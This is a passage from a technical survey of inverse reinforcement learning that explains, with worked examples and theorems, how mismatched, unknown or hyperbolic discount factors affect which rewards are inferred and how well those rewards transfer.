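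The best γ was below 0.99 in all four tasks and at every amount of data, and the best number of steps was below 20. When demonstrations were limited, errors typically fell as the horizon lengthened and then rose sharply beyond the best value. The best horizon was long with very few demonstrations, shorter with a moderate number, and longer again with more. Xu and colleagues suggest that with almost no data, a long horizon is worth the risk because it lets the algorithm guess what the demonstrator would do in nearby states.

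Choosing γ by cross-validation worked almost as well as choosing the best γ using the demonstrator's actions in every state, and clearly better than using the demonstrator's own discount factor. This is good evidence that a shorter horizon helps these algorithms copy behaviour in small grid worlds, whatever the theoretical explanation.

One plausible cause is that the linear-programming version sets all the demonstrator's transition probabilities to zero in any state without a demonstration, as though the run ended there. The longer the horizon, the more of each action's estimated value depends on what happens beyond such gaps. In the maximum-entropy experiments, some of the benefit may have come from how the data were collected. Xu and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrated steps constant and matched the length of each demonstration to the horizon. A budget of 100 steps would therefore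 give five demonstrations at a horizon of 20 but twenty at a horizon of 5, each with a random starting point.

The experiments count the states where the machine and the demonstrator choose differently, but don't measure lost reward. Arora and Doshi object to such counts because one wrong action in a crucial state can matter more than many wrong actions elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues infer a reward at a discount factor γ lower than the demonstrator's, then optimise it at the same γ. They use the demonstrator's discount factor only to evaluate the resulting policy. They did not test whether the inferred reward would work at 0.99, and there is no reason to expect it to. Suppose a machine that uses γ = 0.5 observes the demonstrator in the detour example, whose discount factor is 0.9, and infers rewards of 20 and −22 along the detour and 8 for the direct route. At 0.5 the detour is worth 9, so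 the machine takes it, as the demonstrator does. At 0.9 the detour is worth only 0.2, so the machine takes the direct route. Xu and colleagues therefore propose learning the reward and the horizon together as a pair.

*Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) investigates using a lower discount factor in a related problem, where a machine learns from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of recordings of worse behaviour. Methods for this problem often match how frequently the expert visits each state and takes each action, but sampling errors in the recordings can distort those frequencies.

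### What such a reward leaves out

The main objection to the fourth position is that a reward built to reproduce behaviour contains little information about what the demonstrator wants. In the detour example, the advantages of −1, 0 and 0 show that the direct route is a mistake at a discount factor of 0.9, but not that the detour ends with a reward of 10.

This matters when the environment changes. Suppose that starting the detour now leads straight to s2 half the time, with no reward. The detour's true value at 0.9 falls from 9 to 4.5, while the direct route is still worth 8. A machine that uses the old advantages as its reward still takes the detour, because the detour still scores 0 and the direct route −1. Its reward has the old value function and transition function built in. The advantages are also a poor guide to the demonstrator's aims. If the demonstrator is noisy in a known way,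 all the rewards that fit its behaviour have the same advantages, so they can't be used to tell which reward is the true one. If it always acts optimally, rewards that fit its behaviour can have different advantages, and the behaviour doesn't determine which advantages are right.

Skalse and Abate point out that learning a skill and learning someone's aims are different tasks. If the machine will do the same job in the same environment, the designer wants a faithful copy of a good demonstrator's behaviour and can choose whichever discount factor makes the copy most accurate.

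But in that case the machine could copy the demonstrator's actions directly, without inferring a reward. Xu and colleagues note that direct copying generalises poorly to states that the demonstrations don't cover, and that planning with a reward can fill these gaps. Exact advantages can't fill them, because the designer must already know the best action in a state to calculate the advantages there. An inferred reward adds something to the recorded actions only when it links states through their consequences, and the strength of those links depends on the discount factor. When demonstrations were plentiful, Xu and colleagues' linear-programming method made few errors even at very low discount factors, where it was close to copying each action separately.

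## How large the error is when the two discount factors are close

Skalse and Abate proved that any change in the discount factor removes the guarantee that the inferred reward produces exactly the right policies. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they wrote that the policies would "presumably be similar" if the two discount factors were nearly equal. They left this case to later work and suggested studying it with a measure of distance between rewards.

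Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, contrary to their own earlier suggestion, some rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour can be as wrong as a reward can be, however close the two discount factors are. This is a worst case, and it depends on rewards of unlimited size. If the size of the rewards has a known limit, the error also has a known limit, and it shrinks to zero as the discount factors approach each other.

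### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The straight-line distance between two reward functions, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their values, is a poor guide to behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a large distance but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Replacing rewards of 0.001 with −0.001 reverses the ranking, even though the distance is tiny.

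The STARC distance, which Skalse had introduced with other colleagues, first removes the differences that don't affect the ranking. For a given environment and discount factor γ, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping at γ and next-state redistribution. Choose the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide this reward by its length, the square root of its sum of squares, so that scaling makes no difference. If the length is zero, leave it as it is.
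3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

After step 2, each reward is an arrow of length 1 or 0. If both arrows have length 1, the distance between the rewards depends only on the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A reward that makes all policies equally good has an arrow of length 0, and it is at distance 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between rewards at nearly right angles, but their formula gives about 0.71 for a right angle and 0.5 for 60 degrees. Their theorems don't depend on that description.

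The shaping formula used in step 1 contains the discount factor γ, so the distance between two rewards can be 0 at one value of γ and 1 at another. In the example with two rooms, the shaping cancels at 0.9, so the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0. At 0.8, the shaping leaves a penalty that outweighs the true reward for entering room A, so the two rewards rank policies in opposite order and the distance is 1.

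### Distance and regret

Skalse and Abate justify this measure by its connection to regret. Suppose a system switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. The true reward it loses is at most

U × (value of best policy − value of worst policy) × distance

where the values are true values and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the discount factor but not on the rewards. There is also a lower bound of the same form. For any two rewards, some switch of this kind loses at least a smaller constant L times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small loss in the worst case. Any other measure with both properties must agree with the STARC distance up to constant factors, so a different choice of measure can't make the problem disappear unless it gives up one of these bounds.

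The worst case covers every switch to a policy with a higher inferred value, not only the switch to the policy with the highest. Suppose three routes have true values of 10, 9 and 0, but inferred values of 10, 0 and 9. Switching from the second route to the third raises the inferred value from 0 to 9 but lowers the true value from 9 to 0. A system that finds the route with the highest inferred value loses nothing, because that route also has the highest true value.

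The bounds are also relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which can be small. At a discount factor of 0.85, the detour is worth 8.5 and the direct route 8. A system that wrongly takes the direct route loses 0.5, which is the whole gap, so the STARC distance is 1 even though the system still gets 94% of the best possible value.

### However close the discount factors are

Skalse and Abate show in Theorem 55 of their longer paper that the distance between rewards that fit the same behaviour at γ1 can reach or come arbitrarily close to 1 when measured at any other discount factor γ2. The conditions are the same as for their theorem about optimal policies.

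The proof again uses R†, which consists only of shaping at γ1 but ranks some policies above others at γ2. The opposite reward, −R†, also consists only of shaping at γ1, so both rewards predict the behaviour of a demonstrator with no preferences at that discount factor. They rank policies in opposite orders at γ2, so the distance between them there is exactly 1.

For a demonstrator with a true reward R, the rewards R + αR† and R − αR† both fit the behaviour for any number α. As α grows, R makes up a smaller part of each, and the distance between them approaches 1. Moving γ2 closer to γ1 shrinks the leftover part of the shaping, but a larger α offsets this. Because the behaviour does not limit α, the distance can get arbitrarily close to 1 for any change in the discount factor, however small.

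This is the distance between two candidates, and the true reward may lie between them. But as α grows, the two candidates point in nearly opposite directions, so at least one of them is at about a right angle or more to the true reward. Its distance from the true reward is then about 0.71 or more, provided that some policies are better than others under the true reward at γ2.

A similar argument applies to an algorithm that assumes the wrong discount factor for the demonstrator. By Theorem 74, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, however small the mistake and whatever discount factor the designer uses to compare them. A reward of zero everywhere, which needs no data, also achieves 0.5 if some policies are better than others under the true reward.

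Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 and the algorithm assumes 0.89. Some pairs of possible true rewards are exact opposites at 0.89 but produce the same behaviour at 0.9. The algorithm sees the same data for both, so it returns the same reward. The distances from this reward to the two true ones must add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. If the designer compares rewards at 0.9 instead, some of the candidate rewards that fit the data at 0.89 are nearly opposite, so they can't all be close to the true reward.

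### A limit on the regret

The other side of the argument starts from the part of the shaping that doesn't cancel, which is an extra reward of (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s′) for entering each state s′. Let D be the difference between the largest and smallest values of Φ. On any one step, this extra reward can favour one policy over another by at most |γ1 − γ2|D. Discounted at γ2, the weights on all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ2). The system prefers a policy with a lower true value only if the extra reward makes up the difference, so

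regret ≤ |γ1 − γ2| D / (1 − γ2)

No general bound in these terms can be smaller. In the example with two rooms, a potential of −10.01 in A is just enough to make the agent choose B at a discount factor of 0.8. The bound is then 0.1 × 10.01 / 0.2 = 5.005, and the agent's actual loss is 5.

To use the bound, the designer needs a limit on D. Suppose the true and inferred rewards both lie between −M and M on every possible step and differ only by shaping. The shaping term on each step is then at most 2M in size. Discounted at γ1, the shaping terms on a run from state s add up to −Φ(s), so Φ(s) can't be larger in size than 2M/(1 − γ1). Its range D is therefore at most 4M/(1 − γ1), which gives

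regret ≤ 4M |γ1 − γ2| / ((1 − γ1)(1 − γ2)) = 4M | 1/(1 − γ1) − 1/(1 − γ2) |

The regret is at most 4M times the difference between the two effective horizons. Redistribution doesn't change this bound, because the same argument works with expected rewards.

For rewards in this range, the earlier bound on the loss from keeping the policy that was best at γ1 is 2M times the same difference. So if the rewards are bounded and the discount factors are close, the bound for keeping the old policy is half the bound for optimising the inferred reward at γ2. Both bounds are upper limits, and the inferred reward may do much better in a particular case.

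The bound also shows what "close" has to mean. The largest possible difference between two policies' returns is 2M/(1 − γ2). As a share of that, the regret is at most

2 |γ1 − γ2| / (1 − γ1)

The error bound is small only when the change in the discount factor is small compared with 1 − γ1. Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.899 gives a bound of 2%. Changing it from 0.99 to 0.98 gives 200%, which guarantees nothing, because the horizon falls from 100 steps to 50. For the change from 0.95 to 0.975 in Hao and colleagues' sepsis experiment, the bound is exactly 100%.

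### How large a reward it takes

In the detour example with γ1 = 0.9, the system wrongly takes the direct route only if the potential of s1 is far below zero. The table shows the point at which the system switches when the direct route's reward is 8.

| γ2 | The choice is wrong if Φ(s1) is below | Inferred rewards along the detour at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −10 | −9, then 20 |
| 0.89 | −90 | −81, then 100 |
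| 0.899 | −990 | −891, then 1,000 |
| 0.8999 | −9,990 | −8,991, then 10,000 |

Each time the gap between the discount factors shrinks by a factor of ten, the inferred rewards have to be about ten times larger to cause an error. For an error to occur at a discount factor of 0.899, the algorithm would have to infer a penalty of almost 900 followed by a reward of 1,000 from a choice between values of 8 and 9.

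This error is impossible if the designer knows that every reward is between −10 and 10. The agent can reach both s1 and s2 from s0 in one step, and shaping changes the reward for each of those steps by at most 20, so the potentials of s1 and s2 can differ by at most 40/0.9, or about 44. The two routes differ only in whether the agent spends one step in s1 or in s2. The extra reward can therefore favour the direct route by at most 0.001 × 44 = 0.044, which is less than the detour's advantage of 0.99. The general bound is too weak to prove this, because for M = 10 it only limits the regret to about 4.

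### Why the theorems and the bound are both true

For any particular inferred reward, the potential is a fixed function, so the regret falls to zero as γ2 approaches γ1, which agrees with the expectation from 2023. Each inferred reward is therefore reliable within some range around γ1. No single range works for all inferred rewards, because the potential can always be larger, so Theorem 55 is also correct when they are taken together.

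The theorems also measure error relative to what is at stake, while the bound measures it in units of reward. If all the true rewards in the detour example are divided by 100, the direct route gives 0.08 and the detour gives 0 and then 0.1. Inferred rewards of −9 and then 10.1 for the detour fit the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.899 they make the detour worth 0.0799, so the system takes the direct route. The largest inferred reward is only 10.1, but the true rewards are now so small that the resulting error changes the choice. The system loses about 0.01, which is negligible next to rewards of 10 but is again everything at stake in the choice.

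Fixing the length (overall size) of the rewards doesn't remove such cases, because R† and −R† have the same length. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about small errors in the observed policy. Those problems aren't limited to rewards close to zero, because a reward of any fixed length can consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny part that affects behaviour.

How much this matters depends on the demonstrator. Someone whose true rewards are 0.08, 0 and 0.1 would take the detour 50.25% of the time under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. An algorithm could hardly distinguish this from random choice, so a designer should expect to learn little from it at any discount factor. If the demonstrator's choices show clear preferences, a harmful reward must contain gains and losses that are much larger than those preferences and almost exactly cancel at γ1.

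### Which rewards algorithms return

Whether an algorithm returns such a reward depends on how it chooses among the candidates. If it stores a separate number for each possible step and fits the demonstrations by gradient ascent, it repeatedly moves those numbers in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. With a soft-optimal demonstrator, adding shaping at γ1 never changes the likelihood, so this direction has no shaping component, and any shaping in the starting numbers stays in the reward. This could explain why Cao and colleagues' random starting points produced rewards that fitted the behaviour well but were wrong.

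If all the numbers start at zero, the algorithm ends at the fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares, which is also the reward selected in step 1 of the STARC calculation. In the detour example, this reward is about −0.28 for the direct route, 0.28 and then 0.25 for the detour, and −0.25 for each step in s2. The detour's advantage at a discount factor γ is about 0.55 + 0.50γ. This is positive at every discount factor, so the system always takes the detour, which is the right choice at any γ2 above 0.8 and the wrong one below. The inferred reward is badly wrong about the timing of the rewards but causes no error when γ2 is near 0.9.

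A penalty on large rewards has a similar effect. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the smallest candidate can't be larger than the true reward. If size means the largest absolute value, the inferred reward lies between −M and M whenever the true reward does, and the regret bound applies even if the designer doesn't know M. A neural network with a limit on its output also keeps the inferred reward bounded, but the designer has to choose a limit high enough to allow the true reward.

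Sparsity, a preference for few nonzero rewards, is of limited help. If we take the direct route's reward as given, rewards of 0 and 10 along the detour are as sparse as rewards of 9 and 0. A common way to encourage sparsity, penalising the sum of the rewards' absolute values, favours 9 and 0 because an earlier reward can be smaller and have the same effect. The system would then take the detour at every discount factor, including those below 0.8.

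Skalse and Abate outline how to replace the worst case with probabilities. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards with at least 95% probability, and the algorithm returns a reward from that set whenever one fits. Any guarantee that holds within the set then holds with at least 95% probability. They mention sparse rewards and low-complexity rewards as possible sets, but leave specific results to future work.

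A calculation for the detour example shows how much the result depends on the prior. The direct route's reward is assumed to be known, and the detour's two rewards have independent normal priors with a mean of zero. The demonstrations show that the detour is worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. The algorithm then draws a pair of rewards at random from those consistent with this value, in proportion to their prior probability. The table shows how often the system wrongly takes the direct route.

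| γ2 | Prior standard deviation of 10 | Prior standard deviation of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2% | 49% |
| 0.89 | Practically never | 45% |
| 0.899 | Practically never | 9% |
| 0.8999 | Practically never | Practically never |

A small change in the discount factor is safe when the prior roughly matches the size of the true rewards. The same change is risky when the prior allows rewards a hundred times larger, though the risk still disappears once the two discount factors are close enough.

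These are calculations for a world with one real choice. Skalse and Abate's results are purely mathematical, so they don't measure how often algorithms return harmful rewards in larger problems. Hao and colleagues don't measure this in their sepsis experiment either, because they assume the normalisation is correct. A more direct experiment would be to infer a reward once, optimise it at several discount factors, and compare each resulting policy with the best one under the true reward.

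A designer who doesn't know the true reward can still partly check whether changing the discount factor matters. Adding shaping at γ1 to the inferred reward produces other rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. The designer can optimise these at γ2 and see how large the rewards must get before the policy changes. If it takes rewards of 1,000 in a task where 10 is a lot, the change is probably harmless. If rewards of ordinary size are enough, the demonstrations don't determine what the system should do at γ2.

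## When the demonstrator's discounting is unknown or not exponential

Most guarantees about transferring a reward assume a known discount factor for the demonstrator. Recovering the reward from two demonstrators requires both of their discount factors, and restricting the reward's form removes the shaping only if the algorithm uses the correct discount factor. A designer usually has to guess this value or estimate it from behaviour. A human demonstrator may not have a single discount factor, since people don't seem to discount at a constant rate.

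### Assuming the wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove in their Theorem 63 that if the algorithm assumes a different discount factor from the demonstrator's, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to give correct optimal policies at any deployment discount factor, including the demonstrator's own and the one the algorithm assumed. The theorem applies when shaping does not affect the behavioural model's predictions and at least one choice of action affects the next state.

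If the designer uses the inferred reward with a discount factor other than the one assumed during inference, the rewards that fit the data don't all have the same optimal policy. Even with the assumed discount factor, the best policy remains uncertain if the demonstrator used a different one, because the same demonstrations are consistent with true rewards that have different optimal policies under the assumed factor.

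This problem remains even when the form of the reward is known. In the detour example, suppose the algorithm is given that the direct route pays 8 and the detour's first step pays nothing. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 values the detour at 9. An algorithm that assumes 0.6 infers a second reward of 9/0.6 = 15 instead of 10, and a system using that reward takes the detour at every discount factor above 0.53. At 0.7, the system gets a value of 7 from the detour when the direct route would have given it 8. The inferred reward still reproduces the demonstrator's choice at 0.6, so checking its fit to the data would not reveal the mistake.

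### Estimating both from one demonstrator

One response is to estimate the discount factor γ together with the reward. Giwa and Lee tried this in 2021 and believed they were the first. Their method assumes that the probability of a recorded run is proportional to the exponential of its discounted total reward. It starts from random guesses and adjusts γ and the reward's feature weights together, in small steps that make the recorded runs more likely.

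On a 5 × 5 grid where moves succeeded 70% of the time, the estimated discount factor was generally within 0.02 of the true one when few states had rewards, and within 0.03 when many did. In one test with a true discount factor of 0.8, the estimate was 0.79 with 150 recorded runs and 0.80 with 240. On a 121-state grid whose true reward the method could only approximate, 200 runs gave estimates within 0.02 of the true discount factor.

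These results can't come from the demonstrator's behaviour alone. Take a soft-optimal demonstrator with discount factor γ, a state-only reward r and a value function v. For any other positive discount factor γ′, the reward

r′(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1) v(s)

produces exactly the same policy. This is the conversion of a reward to a new discount factor, in a form that keeps the reward state-only. So even unlimited data from one such demonstrator, together with the knowledge that the reward is state-only, don't favour any discount factor over another. Giwa and Lee's method must get the missing information from its other assumptions, such as its choice of features, its limit on the length of a run and its particular model of noise.

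Giwa and Lee warn that different combinations of reward and discount factor can make the recorded runs equally likely. They suggest looking for rewards that are zero in most states, but do not settle how far the data determine the reward and discount factor without that restriction.

### Several demonstrators with unknown discount factors

Cao and colleagues showed that two demonstrators with the same reward but different, known discount factors can be enough to infer the reward. Yao and colleagues study the case where the discount factors are unknown. The demonstrations then provide less information about the reward, and much less in the detour example.

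Suppose three demonstrators have discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and we infer from their choices that the detour's advantage is −3 for the first, −1 for the second and 1 for the third. These choices fit the true advantage of 10γ − 8. But they fit an advantage of 20γ − 9 equally well if the discount factors are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the detour then becomes better above a discount factor of 0.45 instead of 0.8. Even with more demonstrators, we could still infer only the order and relative spacing of their discount factors, not the values.

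Larger problems can be more informative, because each demonstrator makes many choices and the discount factor affects those choices differently. For soft-optimal demonstrators, Yao and colleagues adapt the rank test for known discount factors. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward that explains every demonstrator, or there may be exactly one, up to a constant, that does but is not the true reward. Each new demonstrator adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown value per state, plus its discount factor. Wrong discount factors therefore become harder to reconcile with a single reward as demonstrators are added.

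### Why existing methods don't extend easily

The simplest extension of Ng and Russell's linear-programming method adds up the margins by which each demonstrator's actions beat the next-best ones, and also solves for the discount factors. In a small test problem with three demonstrators, it produced discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. The second and third demonstrators behave differently, but the solution assigns them the same reward and discount factor, so their policies can only be equally good under it.

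The first of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms avoids this. For a given set of distinct discount factors, it finds the states where a single reward can make the demonstrators' actions strictly better than the alternatives. It then picks the reward that maximizes the smallest margin between those actions and the alternatives in these states, with a penalty on large rewards. An outer search repeats this for different sets of discount factors.

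Maximum-entropy methods have a different problem when γ is unknown. If γ is known, a designer can find the reward by maximising a discounted likelihood, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the observed actions, with the action at step t weighted by γ^t. Yao and colleagues prove that if γ is unknown, the solution with the highest discounted likelihood may not reproduce the demonstrators' policies.

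But γ also sets the weight of each step's log-probability in the score. Log-probabilities are never positive, so lowering γ raises the total even if the predictions are no better. For example, if a demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions at every step, a perfect model scores −0.69 per step. The discounted total is −6.9 at γ = 0.9 but only −1.4 at γ = 0.5.

Their second algorithm therefore fixes a set of discount factors, checks whether any reward reproduces all the policies, and tries another set if none does. If several sets pass, it chooses the one whose policies have the highest discounted entropy. Both algorithms search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. In the small test problem, the algorithms needed at most 100 trials, while an exhaustive search in steps of 0.01 would have needed about a million.

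### How well the joint estimates work

Yao and colleagues used three tasks:

- In the "toy" domain, one action leads straight to a final reward of 10 with a probability of 95%. The other two lead to it by way of an extra reward of 6 or 7, but succeed only 90% and 60% of the time. The best action changes at discount factors of about 0.43 and 0.88.
- In the "big-small" domain, the agent chooses between a reward of 2 in one corner of a grid and 20 in another, and each step costs 2.
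- In the "cliff" domain, the agent tries to reach a reward of 20 by a path along a cliff, where a fall costs 10.

They first tested which discount factors let a soft-optimal model fit the demonstrators' exact policies, trying every combination in steps of 0.01. With two demonstrators in the toy domain, every pair of different discount factors had a reward that fitted perfectly. To test these rewards, they optimised each one in 100 new versions of the task, with random transition probabilities and discount factors. For about 40% of the rewards, the resulting policies lost, on average, more than half of the value the best policy would have achieved.

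In all three domains, only the true discount factors fitted when there were three demonstrators. This supports the view that variety among demonstrators can make up for not knowing how they discount, but the search method weakens this support. The search tried values in steps of 0.01. The true values were all multiples of 0.01, so it was certain to test them, but it would have missed any other solution between steps.

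The second algorithm's own estimates were much less accurate.

| Task | True discount factors | Estimated discount factors | Average share of value lost in new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 21% |
| Big-small | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 4% |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0% |

The algorithm correctly ranked the demonstrators from most short-sighted to most far-sighted, but it overestimated nearly all of their discount factors and underestimated none. Yao and colleagues say that the algorithm accepts more solutions in practice than in theory because it only has to match the demonstrators within some tolerance. The estimates were probably too high because discounted entropy grows with γ, so a preference for more entropy favours high discount factors among the accepted solutions.

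The first algorithm lost only 1%, 4% and 0% of the value in the three tasks, but its demonstrators always acted optimally, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. It ranked the demonstrators' discount factors correctly but didn't always estimate their values correctly. In the toy domain it assigned the middle demonstrator a discount factor of 0.35, although that demonstrator's policy is optimal only for discount factors between about 0.43 and 0.88.

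A reward can therefore transfer well even when the estimated discount factors are wrong, as it did in the cliff domain. In the toy domain, however, the second algorithm's loss was 21%, the same as that of the failed extension of Ng and Russell's method. The new tasks changed the transition probabilities and the discount factor together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from each.

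### What makes a discount factor recoverable

The discount factor is much easier to find if the rewards are known. In the detour example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 who takes the detour 73% of the time must have a discount factor of 0.9, because 10γ − 8 = 1.

In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi solve the general problem for a demonstrator that always acts optimally. Given the rewards, the transition function and the complete policy, they find every discount factor at which that policy is optimal. They rely on Smallwood's 1966 result that the optimal policy changes in one state at a time as γ rises. So at each end of the range of discount factors, the policy ties with one that differs from it in a single state. With 100 states and ten actions, that leaves 900 policies to check out of 10¹⁰⁰.

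A demonstrator's behaviour can be consistent with a wide range of discount factors. In one four-state example, the best policy changes at discount factors of about 0.38 and 0.91, so a demonstrator who follows the most far-sighted policy could have any discount factor from about 0.91 up. If the demonstrator's policy can fall up to 10% short of the best value, the same behaviour is consistent with any discount factor from 0.09 up.

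Observing the demonstrator in several environments narrows the range of possible discount factors. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 in four problems with between 10 and 100 states. They changed the rewards and transition probabilities over 20 stages and kept only the discount factors that explained every policy. In two problems this left only 0.90, to two decimal places. In the other two it left 0.87 to 0.90 and 0.87 to 0.91.

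A designer could estimate a person's discount factor from choices between known sums of money, then use it to infer their reward in another task. This would work only if the person discounts money and the task's rewards alike. Even then, the inferred reward would have the usual ambiguity from shaping.

If the rewards are unknown, the observer needs a variable that changes the demonstrator's future prospects but not its present rewards. Economists call the assumption that present rewards stay the same an exclusion restriction. Suppose the detour's final payment is 2 on good days and 1 on bad days, and the demonstrator knows at s0 which kind of day it is. The direct route always pays 1.8. At s1 the demonstrator can also decline the payment and get nothing. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves as follows.

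| Choice | Good days | Bad days |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the payment at s1 | 88% | 73% |
| Takes the detour at s0 | 50% | 29% |

The log-odds equal β times the difference between two Q-values. At s1 they fall from 2 on good days to 1 on bad days, and at s0 they fall from 0 to −0.9. A drop of 1 in what the demonstrator will get one step later therefore lowers the log-odds of its present choice by 0.9, and the ratio of the two drops is the discount factor. The observer doesn't need to know β, which cancels, or the reward for either first step.

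The method works only if nothing else differs between good and bad days. If bad days also made the detour's first step worse by 0.09, the observer would infer a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, and so an effective horizon of 100 steps instead of 10.

### People who change their minds

All of this assumes that some discount factor exists to be found. Extensive research in the behavioural sciences suggests that *hyperbolic discounting* is a better model of people and other animals, as Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight

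1 / (1 + kt)

where k is a positive number that sets how steeply the weight falls. At k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its value, but delaying it from ten steps to eleven costs only about 8%.

This can reverse a preference as time passes. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 considers the choice in the detour example some time before reaching s0.

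| Steps until s0 | Present value of the 8 | Present value of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | 5 |

From ten steps away the detour looks better, so the agent plans to take it. When it arrives, it prefers the direct route. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference this way, because both values grow by the same factor, 1/γ, with each step closer. Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals, a result that Skalse and Abate trace to Strotz in 1955. They also note that people show these reversals in experiments.

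When discounting is not exponential, "acting optimally" is ambiguous because the agent's preferences can change over time. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent and illustrate them with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has 30. At any point before exercising, the agent can go home for a reward of 0. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent prefers it to going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

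- A *resolute* agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naïve* agent makes the best plan from where it stands and doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. It buys the membership and goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change. It knows it would never exercise, so it goes home without buying anything.

Under exponential discounting, all three are the same as an ordinary optimal agent.

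An algorithm that assumes exponential discounting can infer badly wrong preferences for these agents. Buying a membership and then going home is worth −1 at every discount factor, while going home at once is worth 0. To explain the naïve agent's behavior as optimal, the algorithm would have to infer that the agent likes paying for memberships or finds going home more pleasant after buying one.

### What a hyperbolic demonstrator leaves undetermined

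A better algorithm would model the demonstrator's discounting correctly. Several researchers had already designed algorithms for hyperbolic demonstrators, but according to Skalse and Abate, they had not worked out which rewards an observer can tell apart from such demonstrators' behaviour. Skalse and Abate work this out for Boltzmann-rational versions of the three agents.

Their results apply to tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, so without this limit a reward of 1 per step forever would have infinite value. In tasks with this limit, all three kinds of agent exist, whatever the discounting. A resolute agent may act differently in the same state depending on how long ago it started. In the detour example, it takes the detour if it started ten steps before s0, but takes the direct route if it starts at s0.

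For naïve and sophisticated agents, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a generalised form of potential shaping, which changes the agent's Q-values for all actions in a state by the same amount. The Bellman equation no longer holds in its usual form, so there is no simple formula for the shaped reward, but one can calculate it by working backwards from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour for resolute agents.

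How well the inferred reward transfers depends mainly on how much the demonstrator discounts the first step of delay. Let d(1) be the weight on a reward one step away, which is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic discounter. If the system uses an exponential discount factor γ different from d(1), for every true reward there is another that explains the demonstrator's behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies at γ. This holds for all three kinds of agent, and for any task of limited length in which the agent can influence whether it reaches some state before the end.

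If γ equals d(1), the mismatch appears later. With k = 1 and γ = 0.5, both kinds of discounting halve a reward one step away, but two steps away the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem then occurs in at least one environment with enough states for the difference to matter. So no single exponential discount factor is safe in every environment.

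In the detour example, a hyperbolic demonstrator with k = 1 values the detour at 0 + 10/2 = 5. Rewards of 2 and then 6 for the detour would also give 5, so they explain the same behaviour. At an exponential discount factor of 0.9, however, the detour is worth 9 under the true rewards and only 7.4 under the others, so a system that inferred the others would take the direct route, which is worth 8. When the two discount factors were close, only enormous rewards could cause such an error, but rewards of 2 and 6 are enough here because the demonstrator weights the next step's reward by 0.5 rather than 0.9.

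Like the theorem for exponential demonstrators, these are worst-case results. They also assume that the algorithm uses the demonstrator's exact discount function. Skalse and Abate leave the case of a wrong discount function to later work.

### Using a person's reward in an exponential system

A designer who inferred the reward perfectly still wouldn't know what an exponentially discounting system should do for a person who discounts hyperbolically. With the true rewards from the gym example, such a system buys the membership and exercises if its discount factor is above about 0.59, and goes home otherwise. The person wanted to exercise at the start, but wanted to go home once they had the membership. The designer's choice of γ determines which of these preferences the system follows, and data about the person's behaviour can't show which is right.

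Preference reversals can make the inference itself easier, though. If a person with k = 1 has to commit to a route ten steps before reaching s0, the detour's two rewards get weights of 1/11 and 1/12. Relative to the first reward, the second then counts for 11/12, or about 0.92, while in a choice made on the spot it counts for only 0.5. The two choices therefore give the same information as two demonstrators with discount factors of 0.92 and 0.5:

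first reward + 0.5 × second reward = 5

first reward + 0.917 × second reward = 9.17

If the direct route's reward of 8 is known, these equations give the true rewards of 0 and 10. The designer must also know k and assume that each route's rewards are the same whether the person chooses it in advance or on the spot. The advance choice is also hard to measure. From ten steps away, the detour is better by only about 0.11, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would choose it 53% of the time.
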